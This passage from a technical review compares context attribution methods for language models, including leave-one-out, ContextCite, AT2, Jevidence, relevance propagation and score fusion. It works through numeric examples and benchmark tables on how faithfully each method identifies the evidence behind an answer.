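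ARC-JSD, a variant from *Attributing Response to Context*, uses the model's probabilities for every possible next token, not just the tokens in the answer. It measures the Jensen-Shannon divergence between these probabilities with and without a given context sentence, then sums the results over the answer's tokens. The researchers tested it on three question answering datasets, using Qwen2 and Gemma 2 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Its top-ranked sentence matched the labelled one more often than the top-ranked sentences from the gradient method MIRAGE and other baselines, with an average improvement of about 10.7%. That figure measures plausibility, or agreement with the labels, although ARC-JSD's scores come from ablation.

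The divergence doesn't show whether deleting a sentence raised or lowered the answer's probability, so ARC-JSD can rank a sentence that counts against the answer above one that supports it. Suppose a model gives "Stanford" a probability of 0.6 and "San Jose" 0.4. Deleting the sentence about the Broncos changes these to 0.3 and 0.7, a divergence of 0.046. Deleting the sentence about the Panthers changes them to 0.9 and 0.1, a divergence of 0.063. ARC-JSD ranks the Panthers sentence first, even though it counted against "Stanford". Leave-one-out gives the Broncos sentence a score of 0.3 and the Panthers sentence −0.3.

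### Evidence that appears more than once

Leave-one-out gives both copies of a repeated fact a score of zero. Suppose two sentences both state that the Broncos practised at Stanford, and the answer has a probability of 0.9 if at least one is present and 0.1 if neither is. Removing either sentence alone leaves the probability at 0.9, so each scores zero.

ContextCite (Cohen-Wang et al., 2024) reduces this problem by deleting many sentences at once. It draws random subsets of the context, keeping each sentence with a probability of one half, and records the log-odds of the answer, ln(p/(1 − p)), for each subset. It then fits a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which sentences are present, and uses each sentence's coefficient as its score. It fits the model with LASSO, which pushes small coefficients to zero. This suits answers that depend on only a few sentences, and it allows ContextCite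 to use fewer subsets than there are sentences.

In the example, the log-odds are about 2.2 when at least one of the two sentences is present and −2.2 when neither is. They average 2.2 over subsets that include the first sentence and 0 over subsets that don't, because half of the latter include the second sentence. The same holds with the sentences swapped, so each sentence gets a coefficient of 2.2 before any shrinkage by LASSO.

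This advantage shrinks as the number of copies grows. A copy makes a difference only in subsets where all the others are missing, so each additional copy halves the coefficient, which is about 0.14 with six copies. ContextCite could therefore also fail on a set of search results that all report the same fact.

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) compared ContextCite with three other methods. One test, the linear datamodeling score, deletes random parts of the context and adds up a method's scores for the parts that remain. It then calculates the Spearman correlation between these totals and the answer's actual probability. With Llama 3 8B, ContextCite scored 0.97 on TyDi QA and 0.87 on HotpotQA. TokenShapley, which combines hidden states with Shapley-style values, scored 0.39 and 0.12.

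The test favours ContextCite, which fits its scores to random deletions of the same kind. With Qwen3 8B on TyDi QA, deleting only the top-ranked segment lowered the answer's log-probability by 50 for TokenShapley and 62 for ContextCite. On HotpotQA, it lowered it by 3 and 45. TokenShapley, which uses hidden states, therefore found influential text on TyDi QA but mostly missed it on HotpotQA. Because it does more than compare hidden states, these results don't establish how plain cosine similarity would perform.

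### Facts the model already knows

A fact in the model's memory works like another copy of the evidence, but one that can't be removed by deleting text from the context. Basu and colleagues' attribution head marked the context even when the answer came from memory, so it credited text the model didn't need. For someone checking an answer, ablation tends to make the opposite mistake. It gives a low score to a sentence that plainly supports the answer, because the model would have given the same answer without it.

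Trinh and colleagues studied this by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B on cybersecurity documents to teach them new facts. They compared each model before and after fine-tuning on 1,987 multiple-choice questions. Each question came with six passages, three from the training documents and three from documents left out of the training. Fine-tuning did not change which passages supported an answer, but the model might no longer need them afterwards.

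The passage rankings changed considerably after fine-tuning. Trinh and colleagues measured agreement with rank-biased overlap, set to give half the weight to whether the top passage is the same, a quarter to the overlap between the top two, and so on. Average agreement ranged from 0.34 to 0.56 across methods and models. Two random orderings of six passages would score about a third, so the lowest figures are close to chance. Fine-tuning can also change a model in other ways, so new knowledge may not explain the whole shift.

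ContextCite and the two methods based on leave-one-out gave lower scores overall after fine-tuning. The distribution of TokenShapley's scores changed only slightly, perhaps because a passage can resemble an answer whether or not the model needs it. But TokenShapley ranked the passages differently after fine-tuning, with an agreement of only 0.42 to 0.46 between the two rankings, so using hidden states did not solve the problem.

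The passages also overlapped in content. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3 32B gained as much accuracy from the three passages that TracLLM, a leave-one-out method, ranked highest as it did from the full context. Deleting those three removed only 44% of that gain, so the other passages must have contained much of the same information.

Trinh and colleagues think a good method should keep giving a supporting passage a high score even after the model has learned what the passage says. This makes sense for a tool that helps people verify answers, but it conflicts with faithfulness. If the model would give the same answer without the passage, a low score correctly reflects that the answer doesn't depend on it.

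A low score is still ambiguous because the model may have ignored the passage, or it may have used the passage but been able to answer from memory without it. Trinh and colleagues tried to distinguish knowledge in the context from knowledge in memory by applying a rule to each method's scores. The best result was 52% correct, compared with 50% for guessing. The methods were not designed to make this distinction, so the added rule may explain some of the failure. However, changing the score cut-off did not help in the two smaller models.

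### Learning which heads predict ablation

Running dozens of ablations for every answer is slow. AT2, the method from *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, runs them once, on a set of training examples, to learn which attention heads predict their results. The score of a sentence s is

Σ θₗₕ · Aₗₕ(s)

where Aₗₕ(s) is the attention that head h in layer l gives to the sentence, added up over its tokens and averaged over the answer's tokens, and θₗₕ is the head's learned coefficient. Plain averaging is the special case in which all the coefficients are equal, and training starts from there. A head that points to irrelevant text can end up with a coefficient near zero instead of diluting the useful ones.

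To train the coefficients, the researchers made 32 copies of each of 2,000 examples and randomly deleted about half of the tokens in each copy. They adjusted the coefficients so that the total score of the remaining tokens correlated as strongly as possible with the answer's log-odds. This training takes about 64,000 forward passes, but only once per model. Attributing a new answer then takes less than half the time of one forward pass, even if the system has to recompute the attention weights.

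The researchers tested AT2 with Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini on 400 examples from each of four datasets, three for question answering (HotpotQA, Natural Questions and MS MARCO) and one for news summarization. They scored each method by the linear datamodeling score and by how much the answer's log-probability fell after they deleted the five top-ranked pieces of context. On average across the four datasets, AT2 did better on both measures than plain attention averaging and a gradient baseline. It did about as well as ContextCite did when ContextCite used many ablations per answer.

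Plain averaging worked especially poorly with Phi-3.5-mini. In one example, the question asked for the length of Neil Rackers' shortest field goal in a football game. One head in layer 19 focused on 27, 21 and 25, the lengths of his three field goals, while two other heads focused on unrelated parts of the text. Averaging all the heads gave the highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token, whereas AT2 and ContextCite highlighted relevant ones.

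Coefficients trained on a general set of instructions worked about as well as those trained on the task itself, so they seem to capture something stable about each model. There seems to be no simple rule for choosing layers, though, since the largest coefficients were in the middle layers of Phi-3.5-mini but were spread more evenly through Llama-3.1-8B.

AT2's success is good evidence that attention weights contain enough information to predict many ablation results, but weaker evidence that they contain more than embeddings do. The gradient baseline added up the absolute values of each token's gradient, without multiplying by the embedding and without any training. The study didn't train a similar predictor on gradients or hidden states, so part of AT2's advantage may come from the training.

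AT2 also has some of the limits of attention. It adds up separate scores, so it can't represent how two sentences substitute for each other. Like the other attention methods, it can't fully separate evidence for the word the model wrote from evidence for another word that was nearly as likely.

### Human-marked evidence

*Jevidence* (Cheng, Geuter and colleagues, 2026) adapted this approach to System One models, which are language models that choose from a fixed list of answers without writing any text. The method, also called Jevidence, trains a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of a model's internal values, to predict each sentence's leave-one-out score from the attention that sentence receives.

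AT2 averages attention over the tokens of a written answer. A System One model doesn't write an answer, so Cheng and colleagues had AT2 use attention from the last position in the prompt. Jevidence also uses the average attention from several earlier positions, and it gives each head one coefficient for the last position and another for the earlier ones. The researchers trained Jevidence on 44,747 questions without human labels for evidence.

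They then tested it on 3,279 questions from seven datasets in which people had marked the supporting text. Most of these are question answering datasets, including HotpotQA, MultiRC and FinQA, which is about financial reports. SciFact and ContractNLI, which account for 17% of the questions, instead involve judging whether a text supports a claim.

In the table, Hit@1 is the percentage of questions for which the top-ranked piece of text was one that people had marked. AUROC is the same measure as the AUC in Ye and colleagues' tests, applied here to marked and unmarked pieces. Jeff-1.1-Large is a version of Gemma 4 31B trained to choose between options, while Qwen3.6-27B is an ordinary language model prompted to do so. SelfElicit averages attention from the last position over the deeper half of the layers and adjusts for sentence length. BM25 is a standard search formula that scores text by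 the words it shares with the question.

| Method | Jeff-1.1-Large, Hit@1 | Jeff-1.1-Large, AUROC | Qwen3.6-27B, Hit@1 | Qwen3.6-27B, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jevidence | 90.3 | 92.5 | 77.9 | 88.8 |
| ContextCite, 128 ablations | 86.4 | 84.5 | 81.2 | 81.3 |
| Leave-one-out | 78.4 | 77.8 | 73.2 | 76.4 |
| AT2 | 54.9 | 81.1 | 45.3 | 77.6 |
| Attention, last four positions | 76.4 | 90.0 | 13.5 | 60.1 |
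| Attention, last position | 15.6 | 62.9 | 16.2 | 64.0 |
| SelfElicit | 10.6 | 64.1 | 15.6 | 67.4 |
| BM25 | 39.2 | 78.2 | 39.2 | 78.2 |
| Random order | 9.9 | 50.8 | 9.9 | 50.8 |

The results depended heavily on which positions the attention was taken from. In Jeff-1.1-Large, attention from the last position alone was little better than random at choosing the top sentence, but adding the three positions before it raised Hit@1 from 15.6 to 76.4. The same change did not help in Qwen3.6-27B. When Cheng and colleagues turned AT2 into Jevidence one step at a time, the largest gain came from replacing the last position with the earlier ones, which raised the average Hit@1 across eight models from 63.1 to 83.5. Perhaps the models collect the evidence at earlier positions, and the last position uses the result. AT2's low scores here may therefore be a poor guide to how well it works on written answers.

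Jevidence can also be sensitive to how many earlier positions it uses. With a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model trained for these choices, Jevidence's Hit@1 on FinQA rose from 69.3 to 93.5 when it used seven earlier positions instead of eight.

In all eight models, Jevidence matched the human marks better than leave-one-out did, even though it was trained only on leave-one-out scores. Hit@1 ranged from 73.8 to 90.3 for Jevidence and from 62.9 to 80.4 for leave-one-out. AUROC ranged from 86.2 to 92.5 for Jevidence and from 71.5 to 78.7 for leave-one-out. Jevidence also did better when the two claim-checking datasets were excluded. On HotpotQA alone, with Jeff-1.1-Large, Hit@1 was 89.5 for Jevidence and 82.8 for leave-one-out.

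To explain this, Cheng and colleagues grouped the questions by what happened when they deleted the marked text. When deleting a single marked sentence lowered the answer's probability by at least 0.05, the two methods were close, with Jevidence ahead by 1.2 percentage points in Jeff-1.1-Large and 4.6 in Gemma 4 31B. Its lead was 20 to 30 points in Jeff-1.1-Large and 34 to 42 in Gemma 4 31B when only deleting all the marked sentences had an effect, when unmarked text contained the same evidence, or when the model didn't need the document.

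Leave-one-out scores for these questions are mostly close to zero, so the probe learns little from them. It learns from the clearer cases which heads usually attend to evidence, and it can apply the same coefficients where deletion has no visible effect. This is an improvement when evidence is duplicated, because the model may well have used a sentence that leave-one-out missed.

When the model can answer a question without the document, Jevidence still finds the text that a person would mark, but the answer doesn't depend on that text. A high Hit@1 on such questions is evidence of plausibility and, if anything, evidence against faithfulness.

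Wrong answers raise the same problem, because human marks don't show which text led to the error. Jevidence ranked marked text first 89.9% of the time when Gemma 4 12B answered correctly, and still did so 85.1% of the time on the 578 questions it got wrong. For the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model trained for these choices, the figures were 86.1% for correct answers and 68.9% for wrong ones. If a model wrongly answers that the Broncos practised at San Jose State, a person would mark the sentence about the Broncos, but the error may have come from the sentence about the Panthers. Leave-one-out would then score poorly for correctly identifying the Panthers sentence. Jevidence would score well for marking the Broncos sentence, which could also be faithful if the model read that sentence and misunderstood it.

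Cheng and colleagues also had models judge a proposed answer to each of 550 FinQA questions, using the correct number, a wrong number or the letter x. The evidence that Jevidence ranked first hardly changed, while leave-one-out matched the human marks much less often for the wrong number and the x than for the correct number. A method that finds the evidence for a question should give stable results whichever answer is proposed, but the results of a method that explains a particular decision may reasonably change, since a model can reject "x" without using the figures.

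Cheng and colleagues state that they want to find text relevant to the question, not text that influenced the model, so their evaluation suits their purpose. BM25 doesn't use the model, yet its AUROC of 78.2 is slightly higher than leave-one-out's for both models in the table, which shows how different the two aims are.

Jevidence adds 2–7% to the time the model takes to answer, while leave-one-out takes more than 30 times as long. Jevidence is therefore a practical way to find passages for a person to check. The comparison does not include gradients, hidden-state similarity or sentence encoders, so it does not show whether they would do as well with similar training.

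### Relevance propagation and ablation

A detailed comparison of gradient-style methods with leave-one-out used sentiment classification, so it is only indirect evidence about question answering. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) examines layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). This method passes the model's output score back through the layers, dividing it among the inputs to each step according to their contributions.

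Attention complicates layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) because it multiplies attention weights by value vectors, and both depend on the text. AttnLRP assigns half of the score to each and passes the weights' half back through the softmax. CP-LRP holds the attention weights constant and passes the whole score back through the value vectors.

You et al. compared the methods in BERT on two sentiment datasets, SST and IMDb. They calculated the Pearson correlation between each method's scores and leave-one-out scores. They also deleted words cumulatively, once from least to most important and once in the opposite order, and measured the gap between the model's outputs in the two orders. A larger gap means the method separates important words from unimportant ones better.

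| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, SST | Correlation with leave-one-out, IMDb | Deletion gap, SST | Deletion gap, IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |

Holding the attention weights constant more than doubled the correlation on SST but barely changed it on IMDb, where the texts are longer. When You et al. held the weights constant in only some layers, most of the improvement came from the middle and later layers.

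This may seem surprising, because deleting a word changes the attention that the others receive. In the earlier one-layer example, a score that ignored this effect was misleading. AttnLRP includes the effect through a linear approximation, which is accurate only for small changes. You et al. suggest that this approximation can fail badly when a word is removed completely, in which case using it can be worse than ignoring the change in attention.

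They also found that AttnLRP's scores can depend on the order of multiplication. For example, the product x₁x₂x₃ is 24 when the inputs are 2, 3 and 4. If a program starts by multiplying the first two, splitting the score equally at each step gives the inputs 6, 6 and 12. If it starts with the last two, they get 12, 6 and 6. Setting any one input to zero removes all 24, so leave-one-out gives all three the same score in either order.

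Even so, leave-one-out did worse than both kinds of LRP in the deletion test, by a wide margin on IMDb. A long film review usually expresses its opinion several times, so the effect of deleting one word is a poor guide to the effect of deleting many. Agreement with leave-one-out is therefore an incomplete measure of faithfulness. On SST, CP-LRP correlated better with leave-one-out than AttnLRP did, but its deletion gap was slightly smaller.

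### Citing a source and relying on it

A language model can also cite its sources as it writes. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) investigated whether Llama-3.1-8B's citations depend on the model having taken its answer from the cited document. They gave the model short factual questions, each with either a document containing the answer or an unrelated one, and told it to cite the document only if it used that document. For "What is the capital of Uganda?", the relevant document was "Kampala is the capital of Uganda."

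They then copied the outputs of individual attention heads and feed-forward layers from one version to the other. After each change, they measured how much more likely the model was to follow its answer with the opening bracket of a citation than with a full stop.

Many components influenced the choice of citation. Replacing the output of one attention head in layer 15 removed more than 60% of the preference for a citation, but no single head could restore most of it. An early step matched "Uganda" in the document with "Uganda" in the question. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences, though one might expect it to be if the citation depended on where the answer came from.

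Van Dort and Heuss also changed the citations while leaving the answers mostly intact. Making the relevant components 20% stronger restored over 90% of missing citations, with a negligible effect on answer accuracy. Weakening another set of components removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations, with a small loss of accuracy. They conclude that a citation may come from a process that runs alongside the one producing the answer.

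If so, a model can attend to a source without relying on it. An attention head that links matching names would attend to the document about Uganda even if the model could name Kampala as the capital without it. An attribution based on that head could look reliable, because the document supports the answer and human labels would count the attribution as correct.

In a further test on 6,808 HotpotQA questions, strengthening the same components raised the share of responses that cited exactly the right documents from 0.1% to 2.4%. It also raised the share of correct answers from 55% to 64%, so some of these components may contribute to answering as well as citing. Van Dort and Heuss did not trace the components that produce the answer or compare attention weights with the effect of deleting the document. A direct test would delete the cited document and check whether the answer became less probable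 along with the citation.

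## Can attention and embeddings be combined into a better attribution?

Researchers have tried combining attention and embeddings because their weaknesses differ. An attention weight leaves out what the attended token contributes, while a similarity score doesn't show whether the model used the matching text. Some researchers multiply attention weights by gradients in a single formula, which clearly improves on raw attention, although most of the tests involve classification. Others run separate methods and combine their scores. In the main test on question answering, the combination found more of the evidence than any single method, but attention added little once the combination included a text encoder.

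### Multiplying attention by its gradient

Suppose a head puts a weight of αⱼ on token j, whose value vector is vⱼ, and g is the gradient of the answer's score F with respect to the head's output. The gradient of F with respect to the weight is then g·vⱼ, and multiplying it by the weight gives

αⱼ · ∂F/∂αⱼ = αⱼ(g·vⱼ)

This product accounts for the size and direction of vⱼ and, through g, for what later layers do with it, whereas multiplying the attention weight by the length of vⱼ accounts only for size. In the earlier one-layer example, the product equals the weighted contribution, so "Stanford" ranks above "at".

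The product also depends on the chosen answer, so it ranks the context words separately for "Stanford University" and "San Jose State". But like the weighted contribution, it treats each weight as if it could change alone, even though the softmax makes the weights sum to one.

These methods take the gradient with respect to the attention weights rather than the input embeddings, so they use the technique of embedding-gradient attribution but not its scores.

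### Self-attention attribution

Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, applied Integrated Gradients to the attention matrix. For head h, the score is

Attrₕ(A) = Aₕ ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∂F(tA)/∂Aₕ dt

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries and t scales a layer's attention from zero up to its actual values. They approximated the integral with 20 steps.

Averaging the gradient helps where the answer's score, F, is flat. Suppose a head puts 0.6 and 0.4 of its attention on two statements of the same fact, and F is twice the total weight on them, capped at 1. A small change to the actual weights doesn't change F, so attention times gradient gives both statements zero. Along the path from zero to the actual weights, the gradient is 2 for the first half and 0 for the second. The average is 1, so the statements score 0.6 and 0.4.

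In one of Hao and colleagues' examples, BERT judged that two sentences contradicted each other. The separator token had large attention weights but very low attribution scores. The highest scores linked "don't" in the first sentence with "I know" in the second, which makes more sense as a reason for the judgement.

They also tested the scores by disabling attention heads. Removing the two highest-scoring heads in every layer made accuracy collapse, while keeping only those two gave nearly 97% accuracy. They had scored the heads for the correct label, so the choice of heads already contained information about the right answer, which probably inflates the 97% figure.

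In another experiment, which tested words instead of heads, Hao and colleagues added the highest-scoring word patterns to other examples. On the inference dataset MNLI, adding one pattern to the first text lowered accuracy on "entailment" examples from 82.87% to 0.8%. The method clearly found words that the model relied on, though for inference rather than question answering.

The zero baseline is harder to justify. *Timing-Aware and Interpretable Self-Attention for Event-Based Wearable Task Transition Detection* (2026) argues that setting attention to zero doesn't put a standard transformer in a neutral state, because residual connections and other heads remain active. For example, if information from "Stanford" has reached the answer position by layer 19, setting attention to zero in layer 20 doesn't remove it, and the layer 20 scores don't include that earlier contribution.

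The best question answering evidence for this method comes from three tests on RoBERTa by Ye and colleagues, who included it as the existing attention method. It did clearly better than Integrated Gradients in only one of them. Because they didn't test raw attention, the results don't show how much the gradients added to attention alone.

### Carrying relevance through the layers

Self-attention attribution scores the links within a layer. To trace a prediction back to the input tokens, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, changed what attention rollout multiplies together. Rollout, in the version without halving, uses the matrix I + meanₕ(A) for each layer. Their method uses

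Ā = I + meanₕ[(∇A ⊙ R)⁺]

where ∇A is the gradient of the score with respect to the attention weights, R is the relevance that layer-wise relevance propagation assigns to each weight, and ⁺ replaces negative numbers with zero.

A head that has no effect on the prediction has gradients near zero, so it now contributes almost nothing to the average. The gradients and relevance scores also pass through the feed-forward networks, which rollout ignores. The result depends on the class or answer that the researcher wants to explain.

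But replacing negative numbers with zero loses information. A word that counts against the answer gets the same score as an irrelevant one, so a user can't see which text supported a rival answer. The method also replaces negative numbers before averaging the heads. If a token has an effect of 0.5 through one head and −0.5 through another, the effects cancel, but the method gives the token an average of 0.25.

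Chefer and colleagues tested the method on images by removing pixels in order of relevance and measuring the area under the accuracy curve. When they removed the most relevant pixels first, their method scored 17.0, rollout 20.1 and raw attention 24.0 (lower is better). When they removed the least relevant first, the scores were 54.2, 53.1 and 45.6 (higher is better). Using attention weights in place of the gradients gave 18.2 and 52.9, so the gradients improved each score by only about one point.

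For text, Chefer and colleagues compared the highest-scoring words in film reviews with those that people had marked. Their method had a higher F1 score than the alternatives whether they selected 10 words or 80. This is evidence of plausibility in sentiment analysis. They left question answering for future work because the texts in the benchmark were longer than the 512 tokens their BERT model could process.

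Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, then simplified the formula. They replaced R with the attention weights themselves:

Ā = meanₕ[(∇A ⊙ A)⁺]

The running result C starts as the identity matrix, and each layer updates it to C + ĀC. This equals (I + Ā)C, so the calculation is still rollout with different weights. The new version also covers models in which text attends to an image, or a generated output attends to a separately encoded input. According to *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023), tests of the new version included LXMERT, a model that answers questions about images, with the image and the question perturbed separately. This is question answering, but the evidence is in a picture instead of a passage.

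### Attention and Shapley values

A Shapley value is a player's average contribution to a group, taken over every order in which the players could join. Calculating it for words normally means running the model on many incomplete versions of a text. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers*, avoid these runs by calculating the value of a group of words from attention and gradients. They first average over all L layers and H heads:

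M = (1/LH) Σ A ⊙ (∇A)⁺

They then define three games. In the simplest, the value of a group S is the total attention-gradient score from the classification token to its words:

v(S) = Σ M_CLS,i, for all words i in S

The other two games use the scores between pairs of words. One adds the scores in both directions, and the other takes the larger of the two.

Eggen and colleagues tested these methods on BERT models that classify sentiment (SST-2 and IMDb) and news topics (AG News). The table shows how much the predicted probability fell when they masked the top-ranked words (a larger fall is better) and when they kept only those words (a smaller fall is better). Grad-SAM is an earlier method that sums the same attention-gradient products over the whole attention matrix.

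| Method | SST-2, masked | SST-2, kept | IMDb, masked | IMDb, kept | AG News, masked | AG News, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.070 | 0.279 | 0.039 | 0.302 | 0.020 | 0.296 |
| Attention from the classification token | 0.134 | 0.221 | 0.133 | 0.237 | 0.087 | 0.208 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.152 | 0.191 | 0.115 | 0.229 | 0.086 | 0.201 |
| Attention times gradient from the classification token | 0.227 | 0.153 | 0.236 | 0.208 | 0.144 | 0.170 |
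| SHAP | 0.219 | 0.149 | 0.178 | 0.179 | 0.163 | 0.160 |

Adding gradients to attention improved it on every measure, by more than half in all three masking tests. The combined method scored close to SHAP on SST-2. On IMDb it did better than SHAP when words were masked and worse when they were kept, and on AG News it did slightly worse in both cases. It needs only one forward and one backward pass, while SHAP needs many forward passes.

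The Shapley calculation contributes nothing to this result. In the simplest game, a word adds the same amount to every group it joins, so its Shapley value equals its original score, as Eggen and colleagues acknowledge. The calculation does change the scores in the games that score pairs of words, but those games did worse. On IMDb, the game that adds both directions scored 0.125 in the masking test, compared with 0.236 for the simplest game.

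The comparison also leaves out gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, so although it shows that gradients improve attention, it doesn't show that attention improves an embedding-gradient attribution.

### Suppressing similar tokens together

*AtMan* combines attention with embedding similarity more directly. Its basic method multiplies one token's attention scores by 0.1 before the softmax throughout the model, then measures how much less likely the answer becomes. In "Ben likes to eat burgers and", for example, weakening attention to "burgers" has the largest effect on the prediction "fries".

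Like leave-one-out, weakening one token at a time fails when the evidence appears twice. *AtMan* therefore also weakens tokens whose embeddings have a high cosine similarity to the chosen token's. If two sentences state that the Broncos practised at Stanford, weakening both mentions of "Stanford" could reveal an effect that weakening either one alone would not.

This solution can also credit the wrong text. A third mention of "Stanford", in a sentence about where the team doctor studied, would have a similar embedding, so the method would weaken it along with the others and give it the same high score, even if the model never used it.

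The formula as written also has the wrong effect on negative attention scores. Multiplying a score of −2 by 0.1 raises it to −0.2, so the token gets more attention instead of less.

*AtMan* developed the similarity step mainly for images, where one object covers many patches. It also gives a SQuAD example with three questions about one passage. The highlighted text matched the labelled answer fully for one question and partly for another. For the third, the highlighted text was related but missed the answer. One passage is too little to show whether using similarity improves attributions for text.

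### Putting scores on a common scale

It is simpler to leave each method unchanged and combine their scores, but these may have very different ranges. In the made-up example below, a head spreads its attention over a long context, so all the passages have low attention scores. Their cosine similarities are much higher.

| Passage | Attention | Cosine | Sum | Mean after rescaling | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
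| A | 0.022 | 0.76 | 0.782 | 0.90 | 3 |
| B | 0.007 | 0.80 | 0.807 | 0.63 | 3 |
| C | 0.002 | 0.60 | 0.602 | 0.00 | 6 |

Adding the scores selects passage B because the differences in attention are too small to offset B's higher cosine similarity. Min-max normalisation rescales each method's scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Attention then gives A, B and C scores of 1, 0.25 and 0, while cosine similarity gives them 0.8, 1 and 0. Passage A now has the highest average because its lead over B in attention is much larger than B's lead over A in cosine similarity.

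When a method finds no good match, rescaling can make tiny differences look like a strong preference. For example, scores of 0.501, 0.500 and 0.499 become 1, 0.5 and 0. This could be a serious problem for answers that the context doesn't support.

Rank fusion uses only the order of the passages. Passages A and B tie in the example because each comes first once and second once. A common version, reciprocal rank fusion, scores each passage by adding 1/(60 + rank) across the methods. Rank fusion doesn't need the methods' scores to be on a common scale, but it can't distinguish a clear preference from a marginal one.

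A system can also learn how much weight to give each score. *heiDS at ArchEHR-QA 2025* (2025) describes a clinical question answering system that was tested with different weights for lexical, fuzzy and semantic similarity between answer sentences and source sentences. The best setting gave lexical similarity no weight and the other two 0.5 each, with a citation F1 score of 0.27, so an extra signal doesn't always help. With a low cut-off, nearly every answer sentence cited every retrieved sentence, while with a high one, few cited anything.

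### When can a second method help?

A second method can improve the result only if it is sometimes right when the first is wrong. In Ding and colleagues' QuoteSum test with Qwen2, attention found the labelled passage for 79.4% of spans and averaged hidden-state similarity found it for 80.4%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 4.0% of spans (0.206 × 0.196), and at least one would be right on the other 96.0%. If their errors overlapped as much as possible, at least one would be right on only 80.4%, and adding attention could not help.

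The 96.0% is a ceiling that assumes someone always knows which method to believe. With independent errors, the spans divide as follows:

| Outcome | Share of spans (%) |
|---|---|
| Both right | 63.8 |
| Only attention right | 15.6 |
| Only similarity right | 16.6 |
| Both wrong | 4.0 |

Choosing at random when only one method is right would give an accuracy of 79.9%, slightly worse than using similarity alone. To do better than similarity, a combined method has to choose correctly in more than 51.6% of these cases. If it chose correctly in 75% of them, its accuracy would be 87.9%.

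Combining two methods is harder when one is much weaker. In Xiao and colleagues' QuoteSum test, hidden-state similarity was about 30 points more accurate than a text encoder. If the two methods' errors were independent, the encoder would be right in only 18% of the cases where exactly one method was right. A combined method would have to detect those cases without following the encoder in the others.

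Agreement between two methods can also be used to measure confidence. Suppose there are three passages, and each method chooses at random between the two wrong ones when it errs. If attention and similarity have the accuracy rates above and their errors are independent, a passage that both choose would be correct 96.9% of the time. But if their errors overlapped as much as possible and they chose the same wrong passages, they would agree on almost every span. Only 80.2% of those shared choices would be correct, so agreement would give a user almost no reason for extra confidence.

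Shared errors are likely in practice. In Ding and colleagues' setup, the attention weights come from the layer directly above the hidden states, so a misleading hidden state can affect both scores. A separate encoder avoids that dependence but can still make the same mistake for a different reason, as the Vinson Massif example suggested for answers that come from the model's memory.

### Combined citations in question answering

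In *Citation Failure*, Buchmann and Gurevych (2025) tested combinations of already computed scores on question answering. They call it "citation failure" when a model answers correctly but doesn't cite all the evidence. For example, a question asks when a coup took place in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document identifies the capital as Kinshasa, and another reports a coup there on 28 March 2004. An answer that cites only the second document is correct but hard to verify.

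They combined three types of score:

- The probability the model gave to each citation it wrote, with a score of zero for documents it didn't cite.
- Attention from the answer to each document, using either all heads equally, a selected group of heads, or the head weights learned by AT2.
- Similarity between the document and the question plus answer, using the word-matching formula BM25 and a sentence encoder called Dragon.

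The combined score is

M = Σ wᵢMᵢ + b

where Mᵢ is the score from method i. They learned the weights wᵢ and the constant b from labelled examples, separately for each model and dataset. The learned weights can correct for differences in scale between methods, though not for changes in scale from one question to the next.

The main benchmark has four question answering datasets with about 20 documents per question. The table gives the average percentage of the required documents that each method found, counting only questions the model answered correctly. The attention column shows whichever of the three attention methods had the highest average.

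| Model | Written citations | Best attention method | Sentence encoder | Written and attention | Written and retrieval | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.2 | 74.4 | 85.1 | 75.2 | 84.1 | 87.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.7 | 87.3 | 85.0 | 89.1 | 90.8 | 91.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.9 | 84.8 | 85.2 | 88.1 | 89.8 | 90.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 71.1 | 69.5 | 86.2 | 83.3 | 88.3 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 86.8 | 79.9 | 85.9 | 90.6 | 93.2 | 92.8 |
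| Qwen3-32B | 89.3 | 74.6 | 85.5 | 92.5 | 93.8 | 93.8 |

Using all the scores together found more of the evidence than the best single method in every model, by 1.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The gains over written citations alone were larger, but that comparison is partly unfair to citations. Buchmann and Gurevych allowed each method one more document than the question required, with no penalty for irrelevant documents within that allowance. The other methods rank every document, so they could always fill the allowance, but models often wrote too few citations on questions that needed several documents.

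Attention accounts for little of the improvement. Adding it to written citations and retrieval changed the average by between −0.9 and +3.0 points, and it helped only the three Llama models. Adding retrieval to written citations and attention raised the average by 1.3 to 11.9 points. Part of this difference may arise because the retrieval methods used the question in their search, while the attention methods used only attention from the answer.

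This difference also explains why the methods can complement each other. On MuSiQue, whose questions require two to four documents, attention was most useful for finding the document that stated the answer, and the encoder for finding documents from earlier reasoning steps, which often share words with the question. With Llama-3.1-8B, the best attention method found 72.7% of the evidence, the encoder 71.8%, and the full combination 80.9%.

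The results were less favourable on QASPER, a set of questions about scientific articles. Another model judged whether the two highest-ranked passages supported the answer. For all three Llama models, the full combination did worse than the best attention method, by 2.5 to 2.8 points. For the Qwen models, it did better by 0.5 points or less. Buchmann and Gurevych suggest the fixed weights explain this, because the best method varies with the type of question. For instance, attention worked worse when the answer was yes or no, but its weight in the combination stayed the same.

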